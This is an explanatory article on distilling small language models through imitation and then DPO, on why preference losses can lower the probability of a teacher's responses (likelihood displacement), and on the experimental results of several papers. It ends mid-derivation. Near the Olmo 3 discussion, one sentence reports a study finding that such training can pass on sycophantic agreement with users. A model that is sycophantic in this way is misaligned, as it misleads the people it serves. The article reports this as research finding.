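# Training small language models on a stronger model's responses with preference losses, and why this can make those responses less likely

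## What the student is trained on and what the loss measures

Knowledge distillation trains a small neural network, the student, on the outputs of a larger and more capable one, the teacher. Developers of language models use it because small models are cheap to run but converse poorly. *daDPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports scores for two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older model. The version with 7 billion parameters scores 93.8%, and the version with half a billion scores 37.8%.

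A common method for narrowing that distance has two stages. In the imitation stage, the student trains on responses that the teacher wrote. In the preference stage, it trains on pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a chosen response that here comes from the teacher and a worse, rejected one. Training adjusts the student to reduce a number called the loss. Most preference losses depend only on the difference between the logarithms of the two responses' probabilities, and this difference can grow even while both probabilities fall. The student can therefore finish the preference stage less likely to produce the teacher's response than it was at the start, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

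### The probability of a response

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the model computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary as the next one, and these probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response is the product over its tokens:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{|y|}\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

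Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the sequence of response tokens before it. The model is $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ is its parameters, the numbers that training changes.

Suppose a response has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. The probability of the response is the product of these numbers, 0.1. Its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which is −2.30, the logarithm of 0.1.

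Software sums log-probabilities because the product of the probabilities quickly becomes too small to store. A response of 250 tokens, each with a probability of 0.67, has a probability of about $3\times10^{-44}$. A response twice as long has a probability of about $10^{-87}$, which rounds to zero in standard 32-bit floating point. The corresponding log-probabilities are about −100 and −200, which are easy to store. The sum also splits training into one prediction per token. Kim and Rush (2016) explain in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* that minimising the negative log-probability of a whole sentence is the same as minimising it word by word.

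A difference between two log-probabilities corresponds to a ratio of probabilities, so a rise of 5 multiplies the probability by $e^5$, or about 148. Longer responses tend to have lower log-probabilities just because of their length, so following one response through training is more informative than comparing two responses of different lengths. A large change for the whole response can also be a small change for each token. If the log-probability of the 250-token response falls by 10, the response becomes about 22,000 times less probable, but if that fall is spread evenly, each token's probability drops only from 0.67 to about 0.64.

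### Imitation of the teacher

Kim and Rush developed the imitation stage for machine translation, under the name of sequence-level knowledge distillation. Their starting point was an objective that would match the student to the teacher's distribution over all possible output sentences. That distribution has far too many sentences to sum over, so they replaced it with a single output per source sentence, which they found by beam search, a procedure that extends several promising partial sentences in parallel. What remains is ordinary supervised training on text from the teacher:

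$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{imit}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{C}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The set $\mathcal{C}$ contains prompts with the teacher's responses, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over it. *KD4MT* (2026), a survey of distillation for machine translation, calls this "hard" distillation because the target at each position is a single token rather than the teacher's probability distribution over the vocabulary. The survey also calls it "offline" because the teacher can produce all its text before the student's training begins. The method requires only the teacher's text, so a trainer can use it without access to the teacher's probabilities.

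The imitation loss is the negative of the average log-probability the student assigns to the teacher's responses, so when the loss falls, that average rises by the same amount. The preference loss can fall without that average rising.

### Pairs of responses

Each example in a preference dataset is a triple $(x, y^+, y^-)$ of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, the teacher writes $y^+$ and the student writes $y^-$. They justify the ranking by assuming that the teacher is an optimal model, so no judge has to compare the two responses. The same teacher responses are training data in both stages, first as imitation targets and then as chosen responses.

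An earlier and influential version, *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), instead used the strong model, GPT-4, mainly as a judge. Training started from Mistral 7B, an open model with only general pre-training, and the imitation stage used about 200,000 dialogues from GPT-3.5-Turbo. The preference stage used 64,000 prompts, each with responses from four different models and scores from GPT-4. The highest-scoring response became the chosen one, and a random pick from the other three became the rejected one. A chosen response could therefore come from a fairly ordinary model that scored highest on that prompt.

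The order of the stages matters. When Tunstall and colleagues skipped imitation and ran the preference stage directly on Mistral 7B, the model failed to learn from the feedback and did very badly on chat benchmarks. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, both stages helped, but imitation produced the larger gain. They removed 20% of the parameters of Vicuna 7B, a conversational model, to make the student and used the intact model as the teacher. The student scored 26.8% on AlpacaEval before training, 44.0% after imitation and 50.9% after the preference stage, compared with 65.7% for the teacher.

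### The DPO loss

Both groups used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for the preference stage. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it the most prominent of the algorithms that learn from preference data without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from an older and more laborious procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first fit a reward model, which scores responses, to a set of human preferences. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it began:

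$$\max_{\pi}\;\Big\{\bar r(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big\}$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\bar r(\pi)$ is the average reward of the responses that the model $\pi$ produces. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the language model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

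This problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then divides by a constant $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turned the solution around to express the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, it turns out not to matter. In that model the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ is $\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. The remaining part is the implicit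 reward:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y)=\beta\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

It is positive if training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative if training has made it less probable. The DPO loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the implicit rewards assign to the recorded preference, averaged over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

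$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y^+)-\hat r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

In distillation, the reference model is usually the student after the imitation stage, and training starts from that same student. Both implicit rewards are therefore zero at the first step, and every pair has a loss of $-\log 0.5$, or 0.693. A wider gap in favor of the preferred response always lowers the loss further, though never to zero.

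Rafailov and colleagues used a $\beta$ of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for a summarisation task, and Tunstall and colleagues also chose 0.1. Because $\beta$ multiplies the change in log-probabilities, the student can reach a given loss with a smaller change when $\beta$ is larger. To lower the loss on a pair from 0.693 to 0.313, the gap between the two log-probabilities has to widen by 10 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only by 2 when it is 0.5.

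### The same loss from a rise and from a fall

In an invented example with one pair and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the reference model assigns a log-probability of −100 to the teacher's response and −85 to the rejected response, which the student wrote. We would expect the student's own text to be more probable.

Suppose that training raises the teacher's response to −95 and lowers the rejected one to −90. The changes are +5 and −5, so the difference between the implicit rewards is

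$$0.1\times\big[5-(-5)\big]=1,$$

and the loss is $-\log\sigma(1)=-\log 0.731=0.313$.

Now suppose that training lowers the teacher's response to −110 and the rejected one to −105. The changes are −10 and −20, the difference between the implicit rewards is

$$0.1\times\big[-10-(-20)\big]=1,$$

and the loss is again 0.313.

| | Log-probability, chosen | Log-probability, rejected | Implicit reward, chosen | Implicit reward, rejected | DPO loss |
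|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | −100 | −85 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Student after a rise | −95 | −90 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.313 |
| Student after a fall | −110 | −105 | −1.0 | −2.0 | 0.313 |

One student has become about 148 times more likely to produce the teacher's exact response and the other about 22,000 times less likely, but both have the same loss. More generally, adding the same number to the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair doesn't change the DPO loss on that pair.

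In the table, both trained students still give the rejected response about 148 times the probability of the teacher's response. DPO compares how much the probabilities of the two responses have changed from the reference model, so the loss can be low even when the rejected response is still more probable. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for a widely used implementation, defines accuracy as the share of pairs in which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward, so this pair counts as correct for both students.

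The loss does not change when the log-probabilities of both responses in a pair shift by the same amount, and this follows from its derivation. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions produce the same preferences if they differ only by a term that depends on the prompt, and the cancellation of $Z(x)$ relies on this. The log-probabilities of all possible responses can't shift by the same amount, because the probabilities must sum to one. But both responses in a pair can lose probability as long as responses that the loss does not include gain it.

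In *Lecture 6*, from a course on RLHF, Lambert shows this happening in a DPO run on the small model Olmo 1B. The gap between the implicit rewards widens while the log-probability of the chosen responses gradually falls. According to Hugging Face, DPO typically widens the gap by making rejected responses less likely rather than by making chosen ones more likely.

DPO shares the property with a large family of losses. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, write the family as

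$$\ell=m\big(h_w(\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x))-h_l(\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x))\big),$$

where $m$, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are functions of a single number that differ from method to method. In DPO, $h_w$ and $h_l$ subtract the reference log-probability and multiply by $\beta$, and $m$ is $-\log\sigma$. Such losses are called margin-based, the margin being the gap between the two log-probabilities.

### Why the difference matters in distillation

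With ordinary preference data, a fall in the chosen response's probability is not necessarily a problem. In the procedure that Rafailov and colleagues describe, a model produces two responses to a prompt and a person marks the better one. This is only a relative judgment, so the responses could both be poor. If they are, a student that moves probability away from both and towards something better has improved. Yuan and colleagues accept this point, and consider it unclear how the two probabilities should ideally change when the pairs come from models still in training, as in the original RLHF work.

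A teacher's response differs in that the trainer collected it as an example of a good answer. Yuan and colleagues raise the concern about distillation, arguing that when a strong model supplies the chosen responses, their probability should "increase—or at least not decrease". They apply the same reasoning to human demonstrations in mathematics and coding. The argument seems strongest for pairs like those of Zhang and colleagues, where the teacher wrote every chosen response, and weaker for those of Tunstall and colleagues, where the chosen response is the best of four from various models.

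The preference stage can also undo part of what the imitation stage achieved. The imitation loss on a response is its negative log-probability, so for the student in the table whose chosen response became less likely, the imitation loss on that response rose from 100 to 110, even as the DPO loss improved from 0.693 to 0.313.

Expecting the probability to hold steady assumes that the probability of one exact string is a good proxy for how well the student has absorbed the teacher's behaviour. Kim and Rush found that, for German to English, the translation selected by the simplest search had on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability, and those outputs were single sentences. A long answer to an open question will usually have far less, since the teacher could have phrased it in many other ways. A student could lose probability on the recorded wording and gain it on equally good alternatives,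 so experiments are needed to determine whether a fall does harm.

### Likelihood displacement

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, supplied the name and a precise definition. Let $\theta_{\text{init}}$ be the model's parameters before the preference stage and $\theta_{\text{fin}}$ its parameters afterwards, and suppose that training has succeeded in lowering the preference loss over the dataset. Likelihood displacement has occurred for a single pair if

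$$\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x),$$

and it has occurred for the dataset if the same inequality holds on average:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{fin}}}(y^+\mid x)<\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,y^+,y^-)\in\mathcal{D}}\log\pi_{\theta_{\text{init}}}(y^+\mid x).$$

The symbol $|\mathcal{D}|$ is the number of pairs. When DPO starts from its own reference model, as it does in the two-stage recipe, displacement for a pair means the chosen response has a negative implicit reward. In the table, the value of −1.0 indicates displacement and +0.5 does not.

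The definition leaves out the rejected response. For a single pair under DPO, this omits no information, because if the loss on that pair improved while the chosen response's log-probability fell, the rejected response's log-probability must have fallen more.

The dataset version averages the changes across responses, so a few large falls can outweigh many small rises. If the log-probabilities of three chosen responses change by +2, +3 and −9, the average change is about −1.3 and the dataset shows displacement, even though two of the three responses became more probable. Long responses also tend to count more, because the definition uses total log-probability without correcting for length.

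Displacement is measured against the student at the start of the preference stage, after imitation has already made the teacher's responses more likely. Suppose a teacher's response had a log-probability of −130 before any distillation, −100 after imitation and −110 after the preference stage. This counts as displacement, even though the student is still far more likely to produce the response than it was before distillation. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

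## Producing the teacher's responses and running the imitation stage

The method of collecting the teacher's responses determines their quality, and the imitation stage largely determines how probable they are under the student when the preference stage begins. Their quality and initial probability both affect what a preference loss does to the student and whether a later fall in their probability is harmful.

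### From prompts to imitation

*Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (Tiwari, Strubell and Kolter, 2026) uses the standard procedure as a baseline. In its mathematics experiment, the prompts were 12,000 training problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The teacher wrote eight responses to each, for a total of 96,000 responses and 58.3 million tokens. A program compared the final answers with the known ones and kept the 57,380 correct responses.

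Those responses covered 8,739 of the problems. The teacher failed all eight attempts at the other 3,261, so the student gets no examples for these problems, which are probably the hardest. Checking answers also can't detect faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

For programming tasks, unit tests replace the answer key, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. Tiwari and colleagues first removed duplicate tasks and any task that shared nine consecutive words with a question in their test benchmarks. Otherwise, a student could score well because it had already seen the questions.

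Open-ended requests have no answer key or tests, so trainers usually ask a strong model to score the responses. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this scoring cost about $10,000 for Tülu 3, an open training recipe from 2024 with 271,000 prompts. The scores are also imprecise. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which they were affected by length, formatting and similarity between the judge and the model that wrote the response.

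The imitation stage can use every correct response or only one per prompt. For four of the five students that Tiwari and colleagues trained, cutting the mathematics data from 57,380 responses to 8,739 changed accuracy by at most 1.3 percentage points. The exception was Gemma-2-2B, by far the weakest student, whose accuracy fell from 23.2% to 18.0%.

What imitation can add depends directly on who wrote the responses. Geng and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, and trained copies of it on responses from Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes. The student improved only when the writer was stronger than the student itself, and the gain grew with the writer's strength. (This student had already been through one imitation stage, with some responses from GPT-4o, which may have left less to gain.)

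### Picking the chosen response

In 2023, Zephyr used the highest-scoring of four models' responses to each prompt as the chosen response. Tülu 3 did the same with stronger models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, and used GPT-4o to score the responses. Ranking helps guard against bad responses from a usually strong model. But the chosen responses then come from many models, so the student has no single teacher to imitate.

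*SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses no judge. Its teacher is GPT-5-Chat, which was available only through an interface that returns text, so the method could not use losses that need the teacher's probabilities. Before any training, the student answers every prompt once, and these answers become the rejected responses. The student then goes through a brief imitation stage, followed by DPO on the pairs of teacher and student responses.

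GPT-4o scored the results on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own answers. On held-out prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the teacher scored 51.7 and the students scored as follows.

| Student | Before training | Imitation only | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 49.1 |
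| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 51.8 |

The preference stage helped all four students. It also helped on three other sets of prompts, including some on which imitation had not helped. The size of the gain is uncertain for two reasons. Chen and colleagues copied the first two columns from an earlier paper with the same setup instead of rerunning those models. The largest student also slightly outscores GPT-5-Chat, which suggests that the scale can hardly separate good answers near the top.

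SODA works only if the teacher's response is better than the student's. Chen and colleagues expect this to hold for students of 3 to 8 billion parameters, but less reliably at around 72 billion, where the student's answers may be just as good. For problems with a definite answer, I expect it to become unreliable at smaller sizes than that, because the teacher in the mathematics example above got about 40% of its attempts wrong.

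If the teacher was trained with reinforcement learning, responses can also come from that training run, which has already produced many of them and recorded which were correct. Tiwari and colleagues take both the chosen and the rejected responses from this run. Their chosen response is known to reach the right answer, whereas Zephyr's is only known to have scored higher than the other candidates, and SODA's is assumed to be good.

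### How good the chosen response has to be

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen responses limits what DPO can achieve and that the quality of the rejected ones matters much less. They collected five responses per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT on different combinations. Every result is an average over three training runs.

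The larger of the two experiments used 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The untrained student's length-corrected score on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7. When the rejected response was always the worst of the five, the score after DPO rose from 25.8 with low-ranked chosen responses to 36.5 with the best ones. The score varied only from 33.6 to 36.5 across different rejected responses when the chosen response was always the best.

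Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap within the pair, so that comparison mixes two effects. Pan and colleagues used further datasets to separate them. When the gap was roughly constant, better chosen responses added 8.7 points on AlpacaEval in one comparison and 7.1 in another. Widening the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. The quality of the chosen responses had a much smaller effect outside AlpacaEval. In the first experiment, replacing low-ranked chosen responses with the best-ranked ones raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 1.1 points.

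They also explain why DPO can end up close to plain imitation. Suppose that the chosen responses stay fixed while the current student keeps writing new rejected ones. The loss pushes the rejected responses down, but for samples from the student itself these pushes cancel on average:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

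For small $\beta$, the remaining gradient is the imitation gradient on the chosen responses plus a mild penalty for leaving the reference model. In the matching experiment, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval 2, and continued imitation, which trains only on the chosen responses, scored 35.8. The downward push on the rejected responses averages out only with fresh samples. In SODA and most other distillation recipes, the trainer collects the rejected responses once, in advance, so the push remains.

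Using the same student, Geng and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the quality of the chosen responses. They argue that what matters is the difference in quality between the two responses, which they call the delta, and that a student can learn from it even when both responses are worse than its own. They show this most plainly by using the number of bold section headings in a response as a toy measure of quality. Llama-3.2-3B wrote 5.9 headings on average. Imitating responses with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO with three-heading responses as chosen and two-heading responses as rejected raised it to 81.1, with nearly every word a heading. Reversing the pairs lowered it to 1.1, and using three headings in both responses left it at about 6.

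The full-scale test used the prompts from Tülu 3 with new responses. A small model wrote every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family wrote every rejected one, and no judge compared the two. The table gives average scores over 11 benchmarks. The student's average before this training was 57.2.

| Chosen over rejected | Writer of the chosen responses | Student after DPO |
|---|---|---|
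| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several strong models | 63.0 |

The best weak dataset did as well as the original, although GPT-4o rated its chosen responses 3.98 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.44 for Tülu 3. The student also outscored the models that wrote its training responses on individual tasks. Training it to prefer Llama 3.2 3B's responses raised its GSM8K score from 76.0 to 81.5, although Llama itself scores 75.7.

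The quality of the chosen responses still mattered at the low end. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from all pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the model writing the chosen responses approached the student's level, then levelled off. They also improved as the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses widened, up to about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Both groups therefore agree that very poor chosen responses hold the student back. They disagree about what happens above that level, which may be partly because they measured results differently. Pan and colleagues found their largest effects on AlpacaEval, while Geng and colleagues averaged over many benchmarks.

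One of Pan and colleagues' own theorems helps to explain how a student can pass its sources. Let $p^+$ be the distribution from which the chosen responses come and $p^-$ the one for the rejected responses. If the two draws are independent, the model that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{p^+(y\mid x)}{p^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

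Pan and colleagues point out that if $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the result is exactly $p^+$, so the student ends up as good as the chosen responses and no better. But trainers usually set $\beta$ near 0.1, which makes the exponent 10. Suppose responses differ only in whether they are well organised, and 60% of the chosen responses are, compared with 50% of both the rejected responses and the reference model's. With $\beta$ at 1, 60% of the optimal student's responses are well organised. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the relative weights are $1.2^{10}\times0.5\approx3.10$ for organised responses and $0.8^{10}\times0.5\approx0.05$ for the others, so the share rises to 98%. Real training stops well short of this optimum, but the experiment with headings shows a shift in the same direction.

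Geng and colleagues prove a related result for logistic regression, a classifier simple enough that a single vector of weights describes it. They measure a model's quality by the cosine of the angle between its weights and the correct ones, and call this $\alpha_0$ for the student, $\alpha_c$ for the source of the chosen labels and $\alpha_r$ for the source of the rejected ones. The useful part of the training signal is

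$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2),$$

which depends on the difference between the two sources and not on how good either one is. The signal also contains a harmful part, which arises when the sources' errors line up with the student's. With many weights, two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the harmful part is usually small. Their proof covers training for a limited number of steps, because a student that trains too long picks up the sources' errors as well.

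The main objection to such data concerns pairs from only two models. Curci and colleagues note that any habit that separates the two writers also predicts which response is the chosen one. If one model uses some feature of style in a fraction $p_c$ of its responses and the other in a fraction $p_r$, a guess from that feature alone picks out the chosen response with probability

$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

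If 80% of the chosen responses and 30% of the rejected ones contain bullet points, a guess about which response in a pair was chosen, based only on bullet points, is right 75% of the time. Collecting more data doesn't change that. The student can then lower the loss by learning the style instead of whatever makes the answers better.

Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo2-1B, which combines several writers with a judge. This data raised the 1-billion-parameter student by 4.80 points on average over four benchmarks. When they kept the prompts but took all responses from a single pair of models, the average change over several such pairs was −0.14 points. They saw the same pattern with six other students, and adding more writers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they tried. These results are hard to reconcile with those of Geng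 and colleagues, who matched the performance of the OLMo 2 preference data using a single pair of Qwen models. However, their student had 7 billion parameters, and the two groups used different writers and different versions of the DPO loss. The objection applies to distillation in particular, because all the responses come from a single pair of models when one teacher writes every chosen response and one student writes every rejected one.

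*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a recent open model family, describes using both kinds of data. The developers first tried to update the OLMo 2 data by using better models to write the responses, but saw no improvement. They suspected that all the models had become too good, which left too little contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Judge-scored pairs with a deliberately larger contrast worked better, and combining these with pairs from a large and a small model worked better still. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the original large-and-small pair as Qwen3-32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3-0.6B for the rejected ones. That study finds that such training can also pass on a tendency to agree with the user, even though the data are neutral.

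These results weaken the premise that the chosen response is an ideal that training should make more likely. If the student learns from the difference between the chosen and rejected responses, the chosen response only shows which way the student should change. A student that writes 81 headings must give very little probability to responses with three, and this was an improvement by that experiment's measure.

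The premise is safer when the teacher is much stronger than the student. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, and only two made the student worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. Both responses were far better than the student's own, and the log-probabilities of both fell during training. Geng and colleagues suggest that the student was learning to avoid good behaviour, though this remains a conjecture. The quality of the chosen responses alone can't explain the harm, because the same strong model's responses helped when even smaller models wrote the rejected ones.

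### Reusing the teacher's training samples

Tiwari and colleagues study teachers trained with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). This reinforcement-learning method samples a group of responses to each problem, marks each as right or wrong, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Trainers normally discard these samples and have the finished teacher generate new ones. Tiwari and colleagues ask whether the old samples can be used instead.

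The experiments used three teachers, each trained by reinforcement learning with 16 samples per problem. The first mathematics teacher, Qwen3-4B, was trained on the 12,000 MATH problems and yielded 239,592 samples. The second, Qwen3-8B, was trained on DeepScaler and yielded 122,880. A programming teacher, also Qwen3-4B, yielded 61,440. The five students were Qwen2.5-1.5B, SmolLM3-3B, Gemma-2-2B, LFM2.5-1.2B and Qwen3-4B, none of which had chat training. Two of the teachers started from this same Qwen3-4B model, so they differ from that student only by their reinforcement learning.

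The samples vary a lot in quality, since many date from early in the teacher's training. Imitating one random correct sample per problem gave worse results than standard distillation for every mathematics student. Tiwari and colleagues therefore select the data in two steps:

1. They divide the problems by how often the teacher solved them. Problems with only correct samples go to the imitation stage, and problems with both correct and incorrect samples go to DPO, from easy to hard.
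2. For each problem they keep the correct sample with the highest average log-probability per token under the teacher. For DPO they also keep the incorrect sample with the highest value.

The selection scores each response by the teacher's average log-probability per token, $\bar\ell(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$, to avoid favouring short responses. GRPO already computes this value for the teacher, so the selection needs no extra computation. It is meant to replace GRAPE, a rule that keeps the correct response most likely under the untrained student. GRAPE is based on the idea that a student learns more easily from text close to what it would write, but it requires the trainer to run every sample through every new student. The substitute works to the extent that teacher and student rank the samples alike, and this agreement was highest for the Qwen3 students and lowest for Gemma-2-2B.

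When imitation was the only stage, GRAPE scored a little over one point higher than selection by the teacher's likelihood on MATH500, a test set of 500 MATH problems, and the two rules did about equally well in programming. Selection by the teacher's likelihood beat random selection by 1.5 points for imitation and 1.7 for DPO. The order of the problems made less difference.

The next table shows percentage accuracy on MATH500 with data from the first teacher. "DPO alone" uses the selected pairs without an imitation stage.

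| Student | Before | Standard distillation | Imitation, random samples | DPO alone | Imitation, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.3 | 51.0 | 46.3 | 52.5 | 54.6 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 55.1 | 57.8 | 54.6 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.8 | 23.2 | 18.6 | 4.3 | 17.1 |
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 37.9 | 49.7 | 47.5 | 49.1 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.7 | 74.9 | 72.2 | 76.2 | 75.5 |

With this teacher, the two-stage recipe beat standard distillation for every student except Gemma-2-2B. With the second teacher, it trailed by 1.5 points on average. Over both teachers, it scored 0.37 points lower across all five mathematics benchmarks and 0.89 points higher in programming. The 95% confidence intervals for both figures include zero, so the recipe roughly matches standard distillation without any new text from the teacher. The imitation stage needed only 519 responses from the first teacher.

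Tiwari and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so their confidence intervals account for the choice of test problems but not for variation between training runs. A difference of a point or two between methods may therefore mean little. They also used MATH500 to choose each student's checkpoint, which probably makes all the MATH500 scores slightly too high. Gemma-2-2B's failure under DPO alone is too large for either problem to explain, and it happened with both teachers.

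### Why DPO alone failed for some students

Gemma-2-2B assigned the chosen responses the lowest probability of the five students. Tiwari and colleagues compared DPO with imitation of the same correct responses. DPO did at least as well for most students, but it did worse for those that had assigned these responses the lowest probability, which were Gemma-2-2B with both teachers and LFM2.5-1.2B with the second teacher.

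Their explanation starts from the fact that every pair begins with a gap of zero between its implicit rewards, whether the student finds the responses plausible or nearly impossible. When both responses are very unlikely, the first training steps can change their log-probabilities by a large amount. The gap then becomes wide before the student has learned what distinguishes a correct solution, and a wide gap switches the training signal off. The gradient of the DPO loss on a pair has the form

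$$-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)\big],$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the implicit rewards. The weight $\sigma(-\Delta)$ is 0.5 at the start and only 0.007 when $\Delta$ reaches 5.

With $\beta$ at 0.1, as in these experiments, $\Delta$ reaches 5 when the difference between the two log-probabilities has changed by 50. The first teacher's samples average about 700 tokens, so this takes a change of only 0.07 per token in one response's log-probability relative to the other's. That change could come entirely from the rejected response becoming less likely, which would leave the chosen one as improbable as before. The imitation loss falls only if the chosen response becomes more likely.

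An imitation stage before DPO should therefore help these students, and it did. Gemma-2-2B scored 4.3% on MATH500 after DPO alone and 17.1% when imitation came first. Adding the imitation stage improved LFM2.5-1.2B by 1.9 points with one teacher and 7.2 with the other. The other three students already gave the chosen responses a fair probability, and adding the stage changed their results by at most three points in either direction.

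For Gemma-2-2B, however, all of the benefit seems to come from imitation. With the second teacher, the student scored 16.7% after the imitation stage and 16.6% after the DPO that followed. With the first, its average over the mathematics benchmarks fell from 13.8% to 13.6% after DPO. Following the imitation stage, DPO no longer harmed this student, but it didn't help either. Standard distillation, which uses only imitation, still gave the best results with both teachers.

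## How the loss lowers the probability of the teacher's response

A training step on the DPO loss widens the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities, but the log-probability of the teacher's response can rise or fall, depending on the gradients of the two responses. A response's gradient is a list with one number for each of the student's parameters, giving the rate at which the response's log-probability changes as that parameter increases. Yuan and colleagues use these gradients to calculate how a single step changes each response's log-probability.

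### One training step

Let $g_+$ be the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)$ and $g_-$ the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)$. For one pair, a step of gradient descent changes the parameters by

$$C\,(g_+-g_-),\qquad C=\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta),$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\Delta$ is again the gap between the implicit rewards. The step adds a multiple of the chosen response's gradient and subtracts the same multiple of the rejected one's.

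For a small step, the change in a log-probability is roughly the inner product of its gradient with the change in the parameters. (An inner product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is positive when they point in broadly the same direction.) The changes in the two log-probabilities, $\delta_+$ and $\delta_-$, are therefore

$$\delta_+\approx C\big(\|g_+\|^2-\langle g_+,g_-\rangle\big),$$
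$$\delta_-\approx C\big(\langle g_+,g_-\rangle-\|g_-\|^2\big).$$

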